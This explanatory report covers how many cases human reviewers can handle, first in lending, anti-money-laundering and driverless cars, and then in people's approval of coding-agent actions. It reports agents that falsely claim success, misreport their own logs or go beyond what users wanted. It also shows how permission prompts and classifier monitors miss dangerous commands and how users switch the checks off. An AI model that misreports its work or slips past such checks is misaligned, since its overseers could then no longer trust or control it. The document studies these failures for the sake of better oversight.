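Low-side overrides are therefore easier to judge, as long as the lender compares their default rate with the predicted rate and its own break-even rate, rather than with the rate on ordinary loans. Suppose an officer approves 50 applicants with a predicted default risk of 20%, and four of them default. Their 8% default rate is twice the 4% rate on ordinary loans, but it is well below the prediction and below the 10% at which the bank in the earlier example breaks even. The prediction may be unreliable, though, because the software was trained mostly on people who got loans, and few of them had scores this low.

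High-side overrides, in which an officer rejects an applicant the software would approve, are harder to evaluate. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 similar applicants whom the software would approve, 60 of whom would default. Each officer rejects 100. The first officer's rejections include 30 of the future defaulters, while the second's include six, about as many as rejecting at random would catch. Both officers have made 100 overrides, and the bank has no repayment record for any of the applicants they rejected.

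Default rates on approved loans give some evidence of each officer's skill. The first officer's rate is 3.3% (30 of 900) and the second's is 6% (54 of 900). The comparison is fair only if the bank assigns applicants to officers at random. If the first officer works in a wealthier town, the lower rate may have nothing to do with skill. Officers also differ in how many people they reject, so Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested starting with the cases that the most lenient reviewer approved, having the software reject more of them until its approval rate matches a stricter reviewer's, and then comparing the failures.

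A more direct method is to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom officers wanted to reject. In the same example, 30% of the first officer's rejected applicants would default, and the bank would lose an average of £1,200 per loan. Only 6% of the second officer's rejected applicants would default, and the bank would make an average of £240 per loan. The test costs the bank money only if the officer's rejections were right on average. It could also harm borrowers who can't afford the debt, so a responsible lender would limit it to small loans and to applicants near the cut-off.

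Two of the studies largely avoided the problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every applicant had already decided how much money to return, so the researchers knew what the applicants nobody chose would have returned. The suppliers with the slider mostly changed how much credit a customer got rather than refusing it, so the researchers could still see the customer's payments. Costello and colleagues point out that most lending data doesn't show which rejected loans would have been repaid, so earlier research had concentrated on bad loans that lenders approved.

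Supervisors inside a bank are likely to have the same bias. A bad approval eventually appears in the accounts beside the name of the officer who made it, but a creditworthy applicant who is rejected goes elsewhere. Unless a sales target encourages approvals, an officer who wants a clean record has a reason to reject doubtful applicants, and this will look like good judgement in the bank's own figures.

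## How many systems can one person supervise, and how quickly?

How many AI agents one person can supervise depends on how often the agents need attention, how long each review takes, and how much harm they can do in the meantime. A loan officer can usually leave a difficult application until the afternoon without making the outcome worse. Someone supervising an agent that is already sending payments can't wait, because it may finish the job while the supervisor is busy with another agent.

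### The parts of a delay

Review latency, the delay before a person stops or corrects a problem, has five parts. Suppose an agent that handles refunds starts paying customers twice, costing the firm £500 a minute.

| Part | What happens | Time in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or a person notices that something is wrong | 4 minutes |
| Queueing | The alert waits for a free reviewer | 2 minutes |
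| Examination | The reviewer works out whether the problem is real | 3 minutes |
| Escalation | The reviewer finds someone with the authority to stop the agent | 5 minutes |
| Action | That person stops the agent | 1 minute |

If the harm builds up at a steady rate, then:

Expected harm before intervention = harm per minute × expected total delay

Here the loss is £500 × 15, or £7,500. Doubling the speed of the examination would save only £750, while letting reviewers stop the agent themselves would save £2,500. If the software paused the agent as soon as it raised the alert, the loss would fall to £2,000, but every false alarm would then interrupt an agent that was working properly.

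The longest part of the delay differs from case to case. At Citigroup in 2022, detecting the problem took longest, whereas Knight's staff saw theirs almost at once and lost most of their time examining it. The European rule that trading alerts must appear within five seconds limits only part of the delay.

The formula underestimates the harm if the rate is rising. If the double refunds started at £500 a minute but doubled every five minutes, the same 15-minute delay would cost about £25,000, more than half of it in the last five minutes.

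It also matters whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. If the firm can recover the refunds from its customers, a late intervention still limits the loss. But an agent that deletes the only copy of a database does all the harm at once, so the expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the deletion finishes before anyone stops it. If the deletion takes two seconds, a reviewer who takes a minute to respond is no more useful than one who takes an hour.

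Irreversible actions therefore need a hard block or a person's approval in advance. For agents that handle money, the FSB suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, or denying them direct access to payment systems so that a person must execute each payment. A long approval queue then delays legitimate payments but doesn't let more bad ones through. A fast response is most valuable for actions that can be reversed only for a while, such as a transfer to a fraudster who hasn't yet withdrawn the money.

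### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person takes to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, decide what it should do and give the instruction. If each AI agent can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can supervise 10 agents (a fan-out of 27 ÷ 3 + 1), because the person has time to help nine others while one works alone.

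This assumes that the agents are all alike, that no two need help at the same time, and that each interaction takes as long with ten agents as with two. Olsen and Goodrich doubt the last assumption, because a person with more robots has to search for the one that needs help and then remember what it was doing. They think this catching up is probably the main limit on fan-out. Later experiments have found that formulas of this kind tend to overestimate how many robots people can handle.

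Random timing alone considerably reduces the number of agents working at once. Suppose the 27 minutes and the three minutes are averages, and the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions, in which short times are common and a few are very long). Each agent then waits an average of about six minutes for help, twice as long as the help takes. On average, 7.5 of the ten agents are working, compared with nine if they take turns perfectly.

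The formula has a more serious weakness for oversight, because a robot can seem to be doing well when it isn't. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. In their experiments, users often noticed such problems before the robot detected them. The agent that pays refunds twice would also be doing well by its own measure and would keep working. Someone who timed how long it ran before asking for help would therefore record a long neglect time.

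A supervisor needs to know how long an undetected error can run before it does unacceptable harm. If the firm will tolerate a loss of £1,000, it can leave the refund agent alone for only two minutes. If each check takes three minutes, the fan-out falls from 10 to about 1.7, so one person can supervise only one agent. Limiting the agent to a tenth of its speed would let the firm leave it alone for 20 minutes and raise the fan-out to 7.7.

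Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. A complacent supervisor would therefore appear to have a higher fan-out than a careful one.

### Working out a queue

Suppose a firm's agents escalate 40 cases an hour to human reviewers, and each review takes three minutes on average. That is 120 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy two reviewers full-time. But two reviewers could keep up only if the cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly three minutes. Otherwise they lose time whenever no case is waiting and have no spare time to make it up, so the queue keeps growing.

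Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, gives the result for larger teams. The standard version assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that review times follow an exponential distribution. If a is the load and c is the number of reviewers, the chance that a case has to wait is B ÷ (A + B), where:

- A = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹ ÷ (c − 1)!
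- B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

With three reviewers and a load of two, A is 5 and B is 4, so the chance that a case will wait is 4/9, or 44%. The mean wait is this chance divided by the team's spare capacity. Three reviewers can handle 60 cases an hour and receive 40, which leaves a spare capacity of 20 an hour. The mean wait is therefore 0.44 ÷ 20 hours, or about 1.3 minutes. About 8% of cases wait more than five minutes.

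| Cases an hour | Average review | Reviewers | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | 2 | – | Keeps growing |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 3 | 44% | 1.3 minutes |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 4 | 17% | 16 seconds |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 | – | Keeps growing |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 5 | 55% | 1.7 minutes |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 6 | 28% | 26 seconds |
| 80 | 1.5 minutes | 3 | 44% | 40 seconds |

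If the volume doubles to 80 cases an hour, the firm needs at least five reviewers. The original three can keep up only if they cut their average review to less than 135 seconds. If they cut it to 90 seconds, the mean wait is 40 seconds, half what it was before the volume doubled.

If reviewers spent less time on each review, a manager who tracked only waiting times and headcount would see an improvement, whether the reviewers had found a faster way to work or had stopped reading. A staffing target can hide rubber-stamping because it usually treats the time per review as fixed, when that is the easiest thing for a busy reviewer to change. Planting known errors in the work would help show whether the reviewers were still reading it.

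### Caseloads in financial surveillance

Banks have long used software to flag possible money laundering, and their staff decide which alerts to investigate. In the US, a bank that finds suspicious activity must report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

Published estimates of how long this takes vary widely. The law firm Sidley (2020) cites a FinCEN estimate of about 20 minutes to evaluate each case. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, put the work at 21.41 hours for each report filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. An earlier survey in the Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and employed over 14,000 people in anti-money-laundering compliance, or roughly five alerts per employee each working day. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy,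 describes a bank penalised by FinCEN where analysts averaged 100 alerts a day, which allows less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour shift.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure counts.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes per case | FinCEN's estimate of total hours, divided by its estimate of the number of cases | Alerts that staff dismissed before they became cases |
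| 21.41 hours per report | All hours spent on alerts, investigations, filing and quality checks at 15 large banks, divided by reports filed | How long any single alert took |
| Five alerts per employee a day | Alerts divided by all anti-money-laundering staff | How many of those staff reviewed alerts |
| 100 alerts per analyst a day | Alerts that analysts at one bank reviewed | Whether the analysts reached the right decisions |

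A staffing rule would depend heavily on which figure it used. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Those reports would take about 9 million hours at 1.98 hours each, and about 101 million at the large banks' figure of 21.41 hours. The large banks' figure may not apply to smaller institutions, and the banks have an interest in a high estimate because they want regulators to recognise the cost of reporting.

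A firm can change its apparent staffing ratio by choosing a different unit. RegTech Analyst's *Why legacy surveillance tools are failing compliance teams* reports that software at one global bank produced 7,000 alerts in a day from 5.5 million staff messages. If each alert took three minutes, the bank would need 44 people working eight hours without a break. It could truthfully report one reviewer for every 159 alerts or one for every 125,000 messages. The second ratio makes the job sound impossible because it counts all the messages, most of which the reviewers never see.

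### Keeping the queue short

The simplest way to make a caseload manageable is to generate fewer alerts. FinCEN (2018) found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced. The law firm Steptoe reports that a banking regulator had repeatedly warned the bank against basing such caps on the size of its staff. The cap lowered the number of alerts per reviewer but did not improve the review. Even with the cap, according to FinCEN, the bank had too few people to review the alerts.

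U.S. Bank knew the cap was causing it to miss transactions it should have reported, because its staff had tested samples from just below the threshold. According to Ncontracts, a compliance software company, the bank should have filed a report for 30% to 80% of the transactions they reviewed. A senior official then ended the tests and kept the caps. Ending the tests was arguably worse than introducing the cap, because such tests take little work and directly measure what a firm misses by sending fewer cases to people.

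Hiring more reviewers doesn't guarantee proper review either. By the end of 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), a settlement with New York's financial regulator, Coinbase hired over 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the alerts and reported in April 2022 that the backlog was resolved.

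Coinbase had already found serious problems through its own quality checks. Three contracting firms had cleared about 73,000 alerts, and when an auditor sampled their work, more than half of the sampled alerts failed. In a sample of 186 alerts of one type from one firm, 96% failed. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again.

Each contractor had roughly 100 alerts, which doesn't look excessive. The regulator blamed poor quality control and training that didn't suit such a large workforce. A failed check doesn't always mean a reviewer dismissed a real crime, but the regulator did find possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase had initially missed because of the backlog. The operation would have looked successful if judged by its staffing ratio or the length of its queue.

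### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published one of the clearest staffing ratios outside finance. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people worldwide were on duty as remote assistance agents in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about every 43 cars. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a car needs help deciding what to do, it sends a request, and an agent offers advice that the car's software can reject.

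It is hard to judge workload from the ratio without knowing how often the cars send questions. If each question takes two minutes to answer and every car sends one every two hours, 43 cars keep one person busy about 72% of the time. If every car sends one every 15 minutes, the same 43 cars need almost six people. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office had asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people intervene.

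According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened this rule. A Waymo agent covers about 14 times as many cars, but these ratios don't show how much attention each car got when it needed it, because the number of questions and the operators' duties may have been quite different.

The companies were more forthcoming about network delays. The senator had asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, answered that a signal takes 100 to 140 milliseconds to reach its assistance centre. Waymo gave median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures don't include the time a question spends in the queue or a person takes to understand it.

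Such a queue formed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some waited in the road for an answer.

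According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

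The standard queueing formula would not have predicted this, because it assumes cases arrive independently. A power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at the same time. Identical AI agents could do the same after a faulty software update. If 60 extra cases reached the three reviewers in the earlier example at once, clearing them would take three hours, because the reviewers can handle only 20 more cases an hour than normally arrive.

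Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the cars were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the assistance system treats each car separately.

The harm from a delayed human response depends largely on what the system does while it waits. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if no one answers its request (Aurora (2026) gives no staffing ratio). This is a sensible default for one truck, but hundreds of cars that stop at junctions at the same time can block a city. Similarly, an AI agent that pauses one doubtful payment does little harm, but a thousand agents that pause a company's whole payroll could leave its employees unable to pay their rent.

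Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would need human answers less often. Like U.S. Bank's cap, this shortens the queue by sending fewer cases to people. The change is much easier to defend if people's answers rarely altered what the cars did, but Waymo hasn't published how often they did. It could check by still sending people a random sample of these decisions and counting how often they disagree with the cars.

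A person's quick answer can also be wrong and make the system's decision worse. The senator's report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote human agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

### When agents produce more than people can review

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act too fast and on too large a scale for their human overseers to keep up. Activity grows with each agent added to the system.

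In queueing terms, saturation begins when the number of cases per hour, multiplied by the hours each review takes, exceeds the number of reviewers. This may never produce a growing backlog, because reviewers may check less under pressure. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can go unnoticed long before a failure gets through. Automation bias contributes to this, as does fatigue from repeated approval requests, which other researchers have measured with LLM agents.

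Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, based on the level of risk. If the agents exceed it, the firm must slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is a sound principle because it limits the agents' pace to what people can review without rushing. But it can also sacrifice speed, which is much of the reason for using agents.

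To set the maximum number of systems per reviewer, a firm can plant errors and compare the share that reviewers catch with ample time to the share they catch under a normal workload. Suppose they catch 80% with ample time and 50% under a normal workload. The workload then accounts for the 30-point difference, and better qualifications alone probably won't remove it. If reviewers catch only 50% even with ample time, extra staff won't help much, and the firm should look at the reviewers' training or the information they can see.

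Reid and colleagues would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, which leaves people more time for the rest. That relies on the software classifying risk correctly. If it wrongly labels a payment as routine, no reviewer sees the payment, so hiring more reviewers would not help.

A rule that one person may supervise at most ten agents would allow almost any workload. Ten agents that each need one three-minute review in an eight-hour day take 30 minutes to supervise. If each needs a three-minute review every five minutes, they create six hours of work every hour. The rule would also set the same limit for agents that draft emails and agents that move money.

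It isn't clear how to count agents for a limit of ten per person. An agent may launch 20 others to do parts of its task, and a firm could combine ten agents into one to stay within the limit. Counting people is almost as difficult. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 employees working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo's 43 cars per person on duty would be about ten cars per employee. A meaningful limit would have to specify the cases that reach each person on duty and the time a proper review takes, and both can change whenever the firm updates its agents.

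## What happens when people approve the actions of LLM agents?

Most research on supervising AI agents concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. These agents often ask permission before taking an action that could do harm. In the largest published test of such requests, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In smaller studies, people caught a larger share of errors when they had better evidence or reviewed finished work, but they still missed many.

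Much of the data comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both companies have an interest in showing that their agents need fewer interruptions.

### The approval gate and its alternatives

Suppose a firm tells an agent to reconcile its suppliers' invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. An approval gate handles each of the agent's actions in four steps:

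1. The agent proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending an email.
2. A rule sorts the action by risk, and low-risk actions run immediately.
3. For other actions, a person sees a prompt describing the action and approves or refuses it.
4. The action runs or stops. After a refusal, the agent can look for a safer method or ask what to do.

In step 2, the two companies differ on which actions need approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files freely, but by default it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks before acting outside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the user can approve one action or every action of that type for the rest of the session. The second option in effect approves a rule, because the user won't see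 the later actions.

In plan review, the agent describes how it intends to do the whole task, and the person corrects the plan before work starts. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) concentrated their effort on this stage so that they would have less to supervise later. But an agent can depart from its plan, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers tended to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done.

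A person can also let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This works only if the person is watching and the damage builds up slowly enough for them to step in. An audit examines the log afterwards, so it can't prevent the first error, but it can find errors that everyone missed. Few developers seem to audit their agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, while only 20% logged or audited what the agent did.

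### What the usage data show

Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Fairly new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the work it does between starting and stopping), while experienced users did so in about 9%.

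Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but users who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions could increase when they stop doing so, even if they pay no closer attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample classified by Anthropic's model, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. The trend may also arise partly because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before their 750th session.

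Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks such a high rate means that many users approve by reflex. But most commands are probably harmless, so careful and careless reviewers could both have high approval rates. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it in a sample of the company's internal work.

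Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. One likely reason is that users may not fully understand what a command will do, whereas a plan concerns their own goals, about which the agent has less information. This fits the evidence from lending, where reviewers helped most when they had information the software lacked. However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because they may also reject a sound plan after changing their minds.

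Some users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or let Claude Code run a type of command without further approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier, a separate AI model, the default approver for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's systems. The user goes back to approving actions if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

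People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps partly because they depended on agents more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

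These answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. But the answers suggest that an employer who certifies people to supervise agents because they review code well could be certifying the wrong skill.

### How many errors people catch

Anthropic's test of permission prompts involved 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the research company running the test replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

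The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users did, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. That is better than guessing, but well below the 1.3 that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved with an ordinary prompt.

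The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed. As at Citigroup in 2022, the automatic control did most of the blocking. If either the classifier or the testers could have refused a command, they would together have stopped 943, raising detection by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

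The classifier's judgement can be wrong, though, so it isn't a hard block. The programmer Willison points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment gives little reason to expect this to help much if reviewers see the same kind of prompt as the testers saw. To do better than the testers, reviewers would need more time, more evidence or a better understanding of the system.

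*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did better when they could run and inspect the agent's finished work. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of these, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks missed. One billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

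Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

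In 23 cases, people did extra checking that was too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing fault, they could have entered a charge and an equal refund and checked whether the balance came to zero. A log of these sessions would show plenty of activity, and in 79% of the cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

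Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results give some support for certifying people's knowledge of the work the agent does, and a reason to doubt a certificate that mainly shows familiarity with agents.

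Feedback may help as well. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after they had seen their first results. They may have learned to check better, or realised that the study contained traps. The effect of seeing the agent fail obviously may be short-lived. When a hidden fault came straight after an obvious failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop needs confirmation.

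### Does asking more often make people less careful?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because each request uses up attention that a dangerous action may need later. The evidence is a simulation whose only human data are Turan's own risk labels for 125 possible actions. An LLM scored the actions, and LLMs playing different characters served as the three "reviewers" in a test of how much people disagree about risk.

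The tired reviewer is a formula:

Reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Their reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous and are spread evenly through the day. If the reviewer sees all 100, they catch about 5.6 of the 10. If a filter sends them only 60 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, they catch about 6.3, even though they never see the other two.

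In Turan's simulation with this capacity, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. These figures depend on the assumed curve. Sending everything could work better if the reviewer tired more slowly or the filter missed more of the dangerous actions.

Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in the session, which is some evidence of a decline. Part of the drop may be a selection effect, because people who approve quickly get through more prompts and so make more of the later decisions. The testers also refused only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, whereas Turan assumes 100%, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them reliable.

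Turan excludes areas such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually becomes known. In those areas, a firm can measure how often the software and the reviewers are right, and use whichever is better. A firm can check many of the actions a financial agent might take, such as paying an invoice twice, this way.

### Prompts that show consequences

An alert reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out relevant facts. In the invoice example, the agent might copy individual invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. To spot the mistake, the reviewer has to know what is in the file and remember the instruction to send only totals.

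Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers for each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
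| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for its effect on unsafe approvals ran from a reduction of 20 percentage points to an increase of four. The display arranged this way didn't tell reviewers whether a request broke the instructions. For example, it might show that the attachment contained individual invoices, but reviewers had to compare this with what the user had asked for. When the problem depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with this display, the same number as with the log.

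Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than a firm should expect. If 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers behaved the same way, those using the best display would stop seven or eight of the unsafe requests and block about 140 legitimate ones. Those using the short description would stop four or five and block about 80. Reviewers would probably become more lenient when unsafe requests were rare, and so block fewer requests of both kinds.

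The display also needs software that tracks what went into each file. In a separate test, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, one agent did something unauthorised in six of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. When parts of the record were missing, the software blocked everything it couldn't assess, and only 77% of legitimate tasks were completed.

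### Do agents erode the judgement needed to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents also do longer-lasting damage than fatigue, which a rest may cure. To judge an agent's work, people need to know how to do the task and understand what the agent is doing. They keep up this knowledge by doing the work themselves, so the more of it the agent does, the less practice they get and the worse they become at noticing errors and taking over. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

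Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approvals to improve their models. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the next version of the agent may produce more of them. This concern is reasonable, but they describe a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

The most direct evidence for erosion comes from an experiment cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026). Coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. This shows that people learn less about a program they didn't write, not that they forget how to program. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 named the loss of their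 own understanding of the code as a concern.

Other results count against a strong version of the argument. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who frequently delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing hidden faults than those who rarely did, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Detection also improved between the two rounds, so at least some lapses seem reversible.

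Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people often don't read explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that oversight is unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven and point out that current rules still require oversight.

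The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that people understand less of the work an agent has done for them. To test whether their general skill declines, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and have a randomly chosen group keep doing some of the work unaided. The answer matters a great deal because Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If skill declines, a certificate earned before someone started supervising agents will gradually become a less accurate measure of their ability.

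### How agents differ from financial software

None of these experiments tested bank staff supervising financial agents. Evidence from trading, advice and credit systems can fill part of this gap, though some of it applies to LLM agents better than the rest.

| | Trading algorithm | Robo-adviser | Credit score | AI agent | Does the financial evidence transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Orders in chosen markets | Portfolios and trades in a set list of funds | A score or a lending decision | Whatever its tools and permissions allow | Only if the firm restricts the tools |
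| Repeatability | Fixed rules in a changing market | Same answers, same portfolio | Same data, same score | May take different steps each time | Partly; tests need many repeats |
| Visible steps | Orders, positions and alarms | Rules that staff can inspect | Often the score and main factors | A long log and the agent's own summary | Yes, on the value of separate records |
| Persuasive explanations | None | Standard text | A list of factors at most | Fluent reasons for its own actions | Poorly |
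| Speed | Fractions of a second | Days to years before harm is visible | Usually time for review | Seconds to hours | Yes, mainly from trading |
| Reversibility | Unexecuted orders only | Often, with compensation | Refusals more easily than loans | Varies with each action | Yes |

Hard blocks work well in trading because many errors show up as an abnormal price, quantity or value. A firm could limit an agent in the same way if the agent's only tool made payments to approved suppliers. An agent that can run any command is harder to constrain. Anthropic's classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, may not want it to delete the history.

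A test proves more when the system behaves the same way each time. A robo-adviser that gives the right portfolio for a set of answers will keep doing so until someone changes the software or its data. But an agent that fails in 1% of attempts will usually pass a single test. A firm would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. The system-level tests that could have exposed Betterment's coding errors are still useful for agents, but the firm has to run each one many times.

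A loan officer may see only a score, whereas an agent's supervisor can often read every step. That doesn't help much if the log is too long or the summary is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an agent's log recorded that it had added three items to an online food order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, in one set of tests, false reports of success made up 76% of failures among agents that explicitly report when they have finished. In another set, false success was rarer where an independent process could verify the agent's actions (3%, compared with 44–52%). The Citigroup trader also found the mistake by looking at a separate system, so the lesson that independent checks help catch errors transfers well from finance to agents.

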